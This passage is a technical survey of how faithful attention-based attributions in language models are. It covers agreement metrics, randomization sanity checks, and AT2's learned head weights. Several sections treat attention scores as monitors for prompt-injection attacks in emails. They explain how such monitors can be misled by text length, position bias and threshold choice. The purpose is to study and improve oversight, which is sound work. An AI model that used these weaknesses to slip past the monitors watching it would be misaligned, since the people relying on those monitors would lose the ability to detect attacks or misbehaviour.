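Gradients, unlike attention weights, can be negative, but the two pure gradient methods still did little better than chance. Depth may be part of the reason, since errors of direction became more common for almost every method when Liu and colleagues added nonlinear layers to simpler text classifiers. Multiplying attention by its gradient more than halved the errors, but this requires a backward pass, and avoiding one is a main reason for using attention.

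### When the other methods disagree too

Jain and Wallace's first premise depends on the other measures of importance agreeing with one another. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues tested this on a recurrent network and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They compared attention with five other methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. On the recurrent network, the five had an average τ of about 0.35 with each other and 0.18 with attention, in line with the 2019 results. On DistilBERT, the averages were only 0.09 with each other and 0.16 with attention rollout. By the 2019 standard, all five would fail as explanations of DistilBERT, and by a wider margin than attention does.

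Even the two versions of SHAP can disagree, although both approximate the Shapley value. A word's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the words could be added. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), the fuller version of the study, reported a τ of 0.81 between the two versions for the recurrent network on short film reviews. For DistilBERT, τ was between 0.04 and 0.18 on all five datasets.

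Neely and colleagues object to using agreement as a test at all. If each output has one correct ranking of its words, low agreement among six methods means that at most one of them can be right, but it doesn't show which. If several rankings can be equally valid, low agreement doesn't show that any method is wrong. They add that τ can be low even when two heatmaps look alike. In one film review, most of the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average τ between them was 0.01. This fits the earlier calculation, since τ mostly reflects the order of words that hardly matter.

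The objection holds against using one attribution method to judge another. It is weaker against ablation, and none of these comparisons included the simplest form, which removes one word at a time. An operator who asks whether a reply would have been different without a certain email has already defined influence as the effect of removing that email. An attention score that disagrees with the ablation is therefore wrong about that question, even if it matches the DeepLIFT or SHAP scores.

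### A better attention score for a language model

Rollout's poor results could mean that attention holds little information about influence or that rollout combines the weights badly. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, offer evidence for the second possibility. Their score, called MACS, takes the largest weight that any head in a layer gives to token $j$ from the current position $i$, and multiplies the results over all layers:

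$$C_j=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\alpha\,\max_h a^{l,h}_{ij}+1-\alpha\Big),\qquad \alpha=0.8$$

The $1-\alpha$ term keeps the product from falling to zero when a token gets no attention in one layer. MACS also spreads attention to the model's own earlier output evenly over the input, but this made almost no difference in tests. Tokens that get attention consistently across layers score much higher. In a model of 32 layers, a token whose largest weight is 0.5 in every layer scores $0.6^{32}$. If the weight is 0.5 in half of the layers and zero in the others, the score is about 43 million times lower.

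Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama 3.1-8B, a decoder, on 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. To test faithfulness, they blocked attention to as much as 20% of the passage's tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and then repeated the test starting with the lowest-scoring ones. The gap between the resulting changes in the model's answer measures how well a method ranks tokens. When they measured these changes by overlap with the original answer, the gap was 0.315 for MACS and 0.323 for AttnLRP, a method that passes the output score backwards through the network. That difference is well within the margin of error. The gap for rollout was 0.082. MACS slowed generation by about a quarter and AttnLRP by about half.

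The other measure was how highly each method ranked the tokens of the correct answer, where 1 is perfect and random scores got 0.113. MACS scored 0.601, AttnLRP 0.565 and rollout 0.147. This result needs more caution because Lan and colleagues used the best-scoring moment in each response, which no one can identify without already knowing the answer. The measure also treats the place a person would look as correct, though the model might have relied on something else. The faithfulness test has neither problem, although it blocks attention, which may favour methods that compute their scores from attention.

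Replacing the maximum over heads in MACS with an average reduced the second measure only from 0.601 to 0.570, so most of MACS's advantage over rollout must come from how it combines layers. Rollout adds up many weak paths, while MACS follows only the direct link from the current position to each token.

AtMan, an ablation method that suppresses attention to tokens and measures the effect on the output, scored only 0.055 in the faithfulness test, possibly because ablation can underrate repeated information, such as the meeting date that an email gives twice. Attention may give both mentions a high weight, which agrees with a test that blocks many tokens together but not with one that removes tokens one at a time.

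These results show that attention in a modern decoder can help identify which text influenced the output, but they come from one model and one kind of task. In question answering, the relevant text is usually a short phrase, like the telltale words in the diabetes records. A summary depends on most of its source, but Lan and colleagues used summarisation only to measure speed and memory. Instead of taking the maximum over heads, a method could also learn from ablation results which heads to trust.

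### Metrics that reward the wrong thing

A method can also score well on a faithfulness metric for reasons unrelated to influence. Many of these metrics measure either sufficiency, which is how well the output is preserved when only the words rated important remain, or comprehensiveness, which is how much the output changes when those words are removed. Some recent versions instead keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score.

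In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a bias in these versions. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rankings are the same, but the first method keeps 2.4 words on average and the second only 0.6. The first will usually look better on sufficiency, because the model has more text to work with. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words and attention kept 17. Random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132) than both attention (0.052) and integrated gradients (0.089).

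To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores $s_i$ to whatever power $\alpha$ makes their average equal a chosen value $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. All methods then keep the same expected number of words, and Huang and Chan summarise the results over values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. They applied the corrected metrics to a Llama and a Mistral model on five datasets. On sufficiency, attention from the last layer beat random scores in both models, by 0.49 to 0.43 in one and 0.46 to 0.37 in the other. On comprehensiveness it was about level with random, at 0.77 against 0.78 and 0.51 against 0.50. Integrated gradients beat random on comprehensiveness in one model and tied with it in the other.

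Results differed between datasets, which the averages don't show. Attention scored worse than random on comprehensiveness in both models for short film reviews, but better than random in both for questions about why story characters act as they do. An operator therefore can't assume that a good result on one kind of text will carry over to another. The methods mostly beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan leave open whether this is because the task needs a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

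Common metrics for explanations of image classifiers have a different flaw. They remove parts of an image cumulatively, from most to least important, so they measure the effect of the least important parts only after removing everything else. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) instead divide the pixels into groups by importance score and remove each group separately. They then compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score also has the larger effect, they add the difference between the two scores to the method's total; otherwise, they subtract it. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a result between −1 and 1.

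Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing each one lowers the model's confidence by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05 respectively. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so that pair counts −3. The other two pairs count +5 and +2, so the result is $4/10=0.4$. Rankings by this metric correlated with rankings by older metrics at only 0.18 to 0.22, while the older metrics correlated with each other at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues found that the older metrics could not distinguish some leading methods from random scores, and that using gradients and information from several layers made attention-based explanations more faithful. Rollout and MACS both use every layer, but rollout did poorly elsewhere, so the benefit of using several layers may depend on how a method combines them.

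Even a sound metric of this kind can miss errors about the direction of an input's effect. Liu and colleagues grouped explanations by how often they got the direction wrong and found that standard metrics gave the groups nearly the same scores. Those metrics average over many parts of the input, which can hide a mistake about the most important part.

### How well gradients track ablations

Critics of attention often treat gradients as the better guide, so it matters how well gradients predict the effects of ablation. In Liu and colleagues' transformers, integrated gradients had a rank correlation of only 0.318 with those effects. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for two recent language models, but it attributes the output to changes in hidden states, not to words.

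Im and colleagues gave language models descriptions of moral conflicts, with and without a suggestion that the person telling the story was in the wrong. They then trained a small network to edit the hidden states halfway through the model, so that its next-token probabilities under one prompt would match those under the other. They used integrated gradients to score how much each edit contributed to the match. To check these scores, they set one edit at a time to zero, reran the later layers and measured how much worse the match became. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. Using only the size of each edit as its score gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53.

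The design favoured high correlations. For each response, the researchers tested the five edits with the largest scores and five others chosen at random. If the top five all had large effects and the others small ones, a method that separated the two groups but ordered the edits within each at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The reported figures therefore do not show that integrated gradients can rank the most important edits against each other. The experiment also avoided the baseline problem, because zero was both the starting point for the gradients and the value used in the ablation. Words have no natural zero, so agreement may well be lower for prompts.

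Gradients are therefore useful for finding candidates to ablate, as Im and colleagues used them, but they are a poor final test of an attention score. Human intuition, which Neely and colleagues recommend checking explanations against, may be a worse test. Many of Gemma's highest-scoring edits were at line breaks and indentation, which a person would probably have dismissed as noise. Yet when Im and colleagues replaced the original model's hidden states at whitespace and at the question with those from a run without the suggestion, the output shifted towards what the model would have produced without the suggestion.

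### What agreement can establish

If an attention score agrees with a particular ablation on a representative sample of prompts, an operator has grounds to use the score instead of that ablation on similar prompts to save compute. This agreement is not evidence that the score predicts the effect of removing text in other ways. For example, MACS predicted the effect of blocking many tokens together, but it may do worse at predicting the effect of deleting a single sentence.

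Attention scores can also agree with ablations or gradients without reflecting anything the model has learned. For example, attention and ablation might both favour rare words just because those words differ most from the rest of the text. Randomization tests can help detect this by checking whether a score changes when random numbers replace the model's learned weights.

Most of these studies compare rankings within one input, while a monitor applies the same threshold to many inputs. Suppose a prompt has three sentences with attention scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and removing them changes the output probability by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. In another prompt, the scores are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, and the effects are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The two rankings match within each prompt (τ = 1). But a monitor with a threshold of 0.25 would flag only the first prompt, where no sentence had much influence, and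 miss the second, where one sentence changed the probability by 0.6. MACS in its final form has the same problem because it rescales the scores at each step to have the same mean and spread, which removes any difference in overall level between prompts. To justify a threshold on influence, researchers would have to pool data from different prompts and show that ablation effects rise with attention scores.

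## What randomization tests show about attention scores

An attribution score that mostly reflects rare words or early positions will look much the same for a model that has learned nothing. Researchers first checked for this problem in image classifiers, where a simple edge detector can produce heatmaps that look like explanations without access to the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that a plausible-looking heatmap can fail.

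### Random weights and random labels

The first test replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers, like those a network has before training, and measures how similar the model's explanations for the same inputs are before and after the replacement. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in a cascade, starting at the output layer and working down until every weight was random. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

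For the linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient explanation is $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. An explanation that stays the same after the weights change can't depend on what the model learned, so it can't help identify what the model learned wrongly.

In the second test, researchers shuffle the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe may be labelled "shirt", and train a new model of the same design on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the model reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They compared explanations of test images from this model with those from a normally trained one. If the two agree, the explanations don't depend on the relationship between images and labels that the normal model learned.

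Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmaps even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the bird in a photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The scores kept a similar ranking by absolute value, but their signs changed, and the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

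Adebayo and colleagues did not test attention. Their weight-randomization test also differs from Jain and Wallace's experiment, which shuffled the attention weights of an otherwise intact model.

### Attention before training

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* describes what attention looks like in a decoder with random weights. Queries and keys have no learned relationship yet, so their dot products are about zero on average, and the softmax spreads each token's attention evenly over itself and everything before it. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) writes this as $a_{ij}=1/i$ for $j\le i$. With four tokens, the weights are:

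| Attention from | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 | To token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Total received** | **2.08** | **1.08** | **0.58** | **0.25** |

The first token receives more than eight times as much attention as the last, only because more tokens can attend to it. A heatmap of these totals would highlight the start of every prompt, regardless of its content. Rollout can strengthen this bias. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, creates a bias toward early positions that grows with network depth. If every layer has the weights in the table, rollout from the fourth token with the usual half-and-half mixing gives the first token a score of 0.26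 after two layers and 0.87 after ten.

Under uniform attention, the last token's weights are all equal, so a monitor that uses only those weights, as Attention Tracker does, avoids this bias towards early tokens. But the ratio version of the focus score then equals the instruction's share of the tokens, so a 20-token instruction scores 0.5 beside a 20-token email and 0.1 beside a 180-token one. Low scores count as suspicious, so the monitor would flag long emails even if the model had never been trained.

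A pattern that survives randomization can still be correct, because the causal mask affects the trained model too. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) showed that the mask in a decoder shifts rollout scores towards early tokens, while the residual connection and position encodings that favour nearby text shift them towards recent ones. They then estimated the strength of the residual connection in each layer instead of fixing it at one half, and for some models also adjusted the attention weights for the value vectors. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the resulting scores by position closely matched the influence they measured with gradients and by blanking out tokens. The average distance between the two profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for rollout without a residual connection. Standard rollout, which fixes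 the strength at one half, was about as far off as rollout without the connection. Because these profiles are averages over many texts, they support a claim that early tokens tend to matter more, but not a claim about which sentence mattered in a particular prompt.

An attention score can also change under randomization for a reason that has little to do with influence. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) reports that attention in randomly initialised models does not concentrate on a few tokens, as it does on the start token in trained language models. Attention sinks therefore come from training. Uniform attention over a 1,000-token prompt would give the first token about 0.75% of the total, compared with almost half in the 15-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. Replacing the learned weights with random ones would thus change average attention greatly, and it could pass the randomization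 test because of a sink that often adds almost nothing to the output.

### Direct tests on attention

The few direct tests of attention used images. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) tested several explanation methods on a small transformer that classifies medical images, each split into 196 patches that serve as tokens. Angelakis replaced all the weights at once and compared the explanations of 28 images before and after.

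| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

*Similarity of explanations before and after full randomization, from Angelakis. Unrelated rankings would have an overlap of about 0.10.*

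Gradient attention rollout combines attention with gradients, then multiplies the results through the layers. RISE is an ablation method that hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output. Both fail the randomization test completely when measured by cosine similarity, since their maps hardly changed, but they pass by the other two measures because the ranking of the patches became almost unrelated to the original.

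The contradiction arises because these maps are smooth and never negative. Suppose three patches have scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, and randomization reverses them to 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00. The cosine similarity is 0.9999, although the most important patch has become the least important and the rank correlation is −1. Angelakis therefore warns against relying on cosine similarity for such maps. Anyone who uses an explanation to find the most important part of an input should give more weight to the ranking and the overlap.

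Plain attention rollout changed more as measured by cosine similarity but kept more of its ranking. About 26% of its top patches stayed in the top group, compared with 10% by chance and 22% for integrated gradients. This suggests that part of the map depends on the image or the architecture rather than on learning, but 28 images are too few to determine how large that part is. The model also had no causal mask and no information about the position of patches, so the bias towards early tokens could not arise. In a decoder, more of the map might stay the same after randomization.

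In the same study, gradient attention rollout outperformed every method except direct ablation on the group-removal metric of Wu and colleagues described earlier. It scored 0.47, against 0.30 for plain rollout, 0.22 for integrated gradients and 0.005 for random scores. Its rankings therefore had some value despite its near-perfect cosine similarity after randomization, although Angelakis treats the good result with caution because of that similarity.

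In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025) randomised the linear layers in an image classifier's attention blocks, from the top down, and report that this destroyed their attention maps. They show example images but give no similarity scores. Their maps multiply attention weights by value vectors and by coefficients taken from the classifier's output, and any of these could have caused the change. The experiment supports their combined method, but it doesn't show that raw attention would pass the test.

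RISE also shows how much the conclusion depends on how researchers interpret the result. In *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains a weather model's predictions, RISE's maps became almost constant after randomization. *GeoXplain* counts this as a pass because the trained model's maps had a structure that disappeared. If the original map is already nearly flat, the same collapse leaves the cosine similarity between the original and randomized maps close to 1.

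### Tests on text

Two papers from 2021 applied randomization tests to text classifiers but did not test attention scores. People might easily cite them as evidence about attention because the classifiers were transformers.

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), integrated gradients and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP based on ablation) on BERT and three related models. For each text, the paper compared the top-scoring quarter of tokens in a trained model with that in a model with a random output part. It also compared two trained models that differed only in their random starting point, which should agree much more closely. It measured agreement as the number of tokens in both top quarters as a percentage of the tokens in either.

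| Method | Two trained models | Trained and randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Only KernelSHAP behaved as expected. But the test randomised only the classification layers on top of the encoder and kept the encoder's learned weights, so the "untrained" model was still partly trained. This version of the test would be meaningless for attention, because the encoder computes its attention weights before the classification layers run. Average attention and rollout would therefore be exactly the same in both models.

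The paper also measured how many top-ranked tokens must be removed before the prediction changes. Even with random classification layers, every method needed fewer removals than a random ranking did. A method can therefore be faithful to a model that makes useless predictions. This isn't a flaw in the method, but it makes beating a random ranking on a faithfulness metric weak evidence that an explanation reveals anything the model learned about its task.

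Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that a method's result can depend on the kind of input. They randomised a BERT sentiment classifier layer by layer, including the encoder, and tested gradient-based methods, mainly integrated gradients. On text, the median cosine similarity between explanations before and after randomisation was close to zero, but on images the explanations kept much of their structure. The factor $x_i-x'_i$ in integrated gradients doesn't depend on the model's weights, and in an image it carries the outline of the object into the heatmap. In text, summing over a token's embedding largely cancels out the positive and negative scores. Without the factor, randomisation changed the image explanations too.

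Attention scores in a decoder have a similar fixed component, the causal mask, and averaging over heads can't cancel its effect because attention weights are never negative. It would be unsafe to assume that attention passes randomization tests on text just because integrated gradients passed them.

No published study appears to have run the weight test on attention scores from a current decoder-only language model. The work on position bias comes closest, since it describes attention at initialization and compares rollout with measured influence, but it covers only average patterns across positions. A proper test would run the same prompts through versions of a model with trained and random weights, subtract the average score for each position, and check whether the remaining scores still pick out the same sentences in both. The label test would be much harder because a language model's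 labels are the next words in its training text, so shuffling them would require a second training run, while the weight test only requires running the two models.

### What the tests can miss

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with two conflicting results. Guided backpropagation again did badly in the weight randomization test. But when they blurred the parts of an image that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation predicted the fall in the classifier's output much better than gradients or integrated gradients did.

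One cause is how the test measures change. An explanation made of fresh random numbers gets an almost perfect result because it has no correlation with the previous one, even though it explains nothing. Binder and colleagues proved a version of this for structural similarity, a common measure for images, and argue that gradients do well partly because they are noisy. Different measures can also give different results for the same maps. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps from before and after randomization of an image classifier's last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00, but a structural similarity of only 0.45 to 0.56.

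Low similarity therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is good. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) concludes from low similarity that the regions its maps highlight "are indeed what the model sees". This doesn't follow, because although the regions depend on the weights, so would the output of many methods that misrepresent the model.

The order of randomization also matters. If randomization starts at the output, the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the test. The rest of the network can't respond to anything those layers filter out, such as the plain surface of a lake, so a faithful explanation should give it a low score both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. Binder and colleagues proved that if a randomly weighted unit receives two groups with the same number of signals, one group at least ten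 times stronger than the other, the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger in at most about 3% of cases. Residual connections preserve still more. When the researchers randomized a late layer of an image classifier with such connections, its scores for 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

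For attention, the order of randomisation matters even more. The attention weights in a given layer depend only on that layer and the ones below it, so for the same text, randomising the top 8 layers of a 32-layer model leaves three quarters of the terms in average attention unchanged. A top-down cascade will therefore make attention look insensitive until the cascade is nearly complete. Starting from the bottom avoids this, and so does randomising everything at once, as Angelakis did.

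The result of a randomization test can also depend on the signs of the scores and on the task. Binder and colleagues cite Sundararajan and Taly's finding that integrated gradients pass the weight randomization test if the scores keep their signs. Attention scores have no signs, so they can't be made to pass this way. Binder and colleagues also cite work by Yona and Greenfeld in which some methods failed because of the task, not because they ignored the model's weights.

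Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. By that standard, there is direct evidence that attention rollout passes, with qualifications, in one small image model. It is still unknown how much of an attention score in a large language model depends on learning.

### Controls for an alarm

An attention score that changes little under randomization is a poor explanation of what a model learned, but it may still work as an alarm. In the earlier example of padded emails, even an untrained model's attention could catch many attacks, because it reflects length. The operator needs to know whether a detector relies on such a shortcut. Two control experiments, adapted from the randomization tests, check for this.

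One randomization test assigns the detector's labels, "attack" and "harmless", to cases at random, leaving the language model and its attention weights unchanged. Researchers then repeat the whole procedure many times, including the choice of heads and the final evaluation. The AUROC should average 0.5, and a higher average means that the procedure inflates its results.

Researchers can easily inflate a reported score by selecting the best of many heads. Suppose they measure the AUROC of 1,024 heads on 50 attacks and 50 harmless emails, and report the highest. If the heads were independent and carried no information, each AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058, and the highest would reach about 0.69. Real heads are correlated, which lowers the figure by an unknown amount. Researchers can measure the inflation directly by repeating the selection with shuffled labels,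 but only if they shuffle the labels before selecting heads.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, ran a shuffled-label control on a detector that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. The detector measures how far each head's attention is from uniform. van Dijk also tried to predict correctness from the length of the prompt, the length of the answer, the final punctuation mark and the number of digits, one at a time. None of these controls could account for the detector's performance. They rule out some simple shortcuts, but not combinations of them or the choice of words.

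The other control is to retrain the detector, using the same texts and real labels, on attention from a model with the same architecture but random weights. The random model can't produce sensible answers, so the texts must include the trained model's answers wherever the detector uses them. If the original detector has an AUROC of 0.92 and the control reaches 0.88, the text's length and layout are enough to achieve most of that performance. The original detector may still be using a better signal, which can be checked by testing it on attacks and harmless emails of equal length.

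A control result near 0.5 is reassuring but doesn't rule out every shortcut. With perfectly uniform attention, van Dijk's measure is zero for every text, so a detector trained on it could only guess. In a trained model, a head that puts all its attention on one token scores the logarithm of the number of tokens, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000. Length could therefore influence the detector for the trained model even though the untrained control scored near 0.5, so the separate comparison with prompt length was necessary.

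A classifier that sees only the text covers more of these possibilities. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses one alongside shuffled labels to check activation probes on five decoder-only models. Its classifier uses word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily. The same comparison would suit an attention monitor. If the text classifier detects attacks as well as the monitor does, the operator could run it instead, without access to the model's internals.

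## Learning which attention heads predict the effect of ablations

Average attention counts every head equally, although some heads attend to the relevant text and others do not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft language model, a report on an American football game and asked for the shortest field goal by the kicker Neil Rackers. The model answered and then listed his field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. While it generated the list, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, but a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 attended to text with no apparent connection to the answer. The researchers' method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), uses ablations to learn how much weight to give each head.

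### One coefficient for each head

To score a part of the input $s$, AT2 adds up the attention that each head gives to the tokens in $s$ and averages it over the generated tokens. This gives one number per head, $A_{lh}(s)$ for head $h$ in layer $l$. The attribution score is a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$\tau_s=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{lh}\,A_{lh}(s)$$

If every coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ were $1/LH$, AT2 scores would equal average attention. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients, regardless of prompt length. Coefficients can be negative, so AT2 scores can be too. But a head's coefficient has the same sign for every sentence, so a sentence that made the output less likely gets a negative score only if heads with negative coefficients attend to it.

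Training finds the coefficients as follows:

1. Take a prompt and one sentence $Y$ of the model's response, and compute $A_{lh}$ for every token of the context, with nothing removed.
2. Remove each context token with probability one half, by blocking attention to it in every head, and record the probability $f$ that the model now gives to $Y$. Do this 32 times.
3. Predict the result of each ablation by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain.
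4. Adjust the coefficients so that the predictions rise and fall with the recorded probabilities, and repeat with other prompts.

The loss for one prompt is the negative Pearson correlation between predictions and results over its 32 ablations:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\operatorname{corr}_j\left(\sum_s v^{(j)}_s\tau_s,\ \log\frac{f_j}{1-f_j}\right)$$

Here $v^{(j)}_s$ is 1 if token $s$ remains in ablation $j$ and 0 otherwise. The logarithm turns the probability into log-odds, which, like a sum of scores, can take any value.

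Cohen-Wang and colleagues started from equal coefficients and trained on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which takes about 64,000 forward passes. Fitting a separate linear model to every new prompt takes at least 32 passes, so training AT2 takes about as many passes as attributing 2,000 outputs that way. After training, AT2 can attribute new outputs without ablations. Operators of some models can skip the training, because the AT2 Python package on PyPI provides ready-made coefficients for a few popular models, including Phi-4-mini.

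The choice of loss matters for a monitor that applies one threshold to many prompts. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive constant does not change a Pearson correlation, and the loss only compares ablations of the same prompt, so training does not encourage scores to be comparable between prompts.

### The top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures of faithfulness. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the output after removing the $k$ parts of the input with the highest scores:

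$$\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X\text{ without its top }k\text{ parts})$$

If removing the top five sentences lowers the probability of a response from 0.5 to 0.05, the log-probability drops by $\log 10\approx2.3$. This drop measures whether a method finds the most important parts, but not how it scores the rest.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers all the parts. It is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results of random ablations, where the prediction is again the sum of the scores of whatever remains. Suppose a method gives sentences A, B and C scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and four random ablations have these results:

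| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Rank | Actual probability of the output | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 2 | 0.40 | 3 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 |

Two ablations are in the wrong order, and each is one rank off. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the LDS is $1-\frac{6\times2}{4\times15}=0.8$. It would still be 0.8 if the actual probabilities were 0.907, 0.904, 0.905 and 0.900, in which case none of the sentences would matter much. A high LDS therefore shows that a method ranks the effects of ablations well, but not that the effects are large.

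ContextCite, the earlier method on which Cohen-Wang and colleagues based their separate linear models, gives a sense of what counts as a high LDS. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that ContextCite's LDS on Llama 3 8B was 0.83 for one question-answering dataset and 0.89 for another. The paper also warns that both the LDS and the top-k drop tend to favour methods based on leaving parts out. AT2 has a similar advantage, since its training uses the same kind of random ablation as the LDS.

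### Results for three models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues attributed responses from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini to the text in the prompt. The tasks were news summarisation and three kinds of question answering, with 400 examples from each dataset. They compared AT2 with average attention, a gradient method and separate linear models for each output.

On Phi-3.5-mini, average attention did poorly by both measures, while AT2 did about as well as the separate linear models fitted to many ablations. In the football example, average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 and a linear model fitted to 256 ablations picked out tokens related to the field goals. AT2 also beat average attention on Llama-3.1-8B. The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, writes out intermediate thoughts before it answers, and the researchers attributed its answers to those thoughts and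 to any text in the prompt. AT2 again beat average attention and the gradient method and roughly matched the separate linear models.

The gradient method simply adds up the absolute values of the gradient for each token, so AT2's advantage over it doesn't show that AT2 would also beat integrated gradients.

The largest coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were concentrated in the middle layers, while those for the other two models were spread more evenly. This might be why average attention did so badly on Phi-3.5-mini, since averaging over all layers would dilute the useful heads. The difference also suggests that an operator can't reuse one model's coefficients on another, and retraining a model could make its coefficients out of date.

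The coefficients transferred between tasks. AT2 did about as well when trained on a general collection of instructions (or, for the DeepSeek model, reasoning problems) as when trained on the task it was tested on. Coefficients trained by removing single tokens also worked for whole sentences. This is good evidence that the coefficients don't just fit the features of one dataset, but all of these were ordinary tasks in which nobody was trying to mislead the model.

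Related work supports weighting heads, though the gain can be small. *RCStat* (2025) ranks heads by a statistic that requires no labelled attributions. On one dataset, using only the top-ranked heads improved attribution accuracy by 3% over using all heads, while using only the bottom-ranked heads reduced it by 61%. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies AT2's method to image regions, also with one coefficient per head and 32 random ablations per example. Replacing the weighted sum with a deeper neural network did not improve accuracy. If the same is true for text, better attributions will have to come from information other than attention weights.

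Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to shorten prompts. For questions that require facts from two of several passages, they kept only the passages with the highest scores and had Phi-3.5-mini or another model answer again. This improved answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by linear models fitted to 32 ablations. The improvement shows that AT2 is useful, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the LDS, because a method could improve answers by finding the passages that the model should have used, whether or not it did.

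### Explainers trained on human judgements

Training data can come from annotations instead of ablations. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words people would mark as the reason for a classification by BERT, which bases its decision on a special token at the start of the text. For each word, ExpNet receives the attention from the special token to the word and from the word to the special token in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer, which gives 24 numbers. People provided the training labels for hate speech, and a language model provided most of the labels for film reviews and ungrammatical sentences.

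Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of these tasks at a time and tested it on the third, using human labels. Its F1 scores were 0.398 on film reviews, 0.468 on grammar and 0.473 on hate speech, while the best of 13 existing methods reached 0.350, 0.356 and 0.396. The grammar result is weak, because marking words at random scored 0.387, more than any of the 13 methods, and ExpNet's 95% confidence interval extends down to 0.389. The comparison also favoured ExpNet, because it could mark any number of words in each text, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number. AUROC does not depend on how many words a method marks, and by that measure some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on grammar and hate speech.

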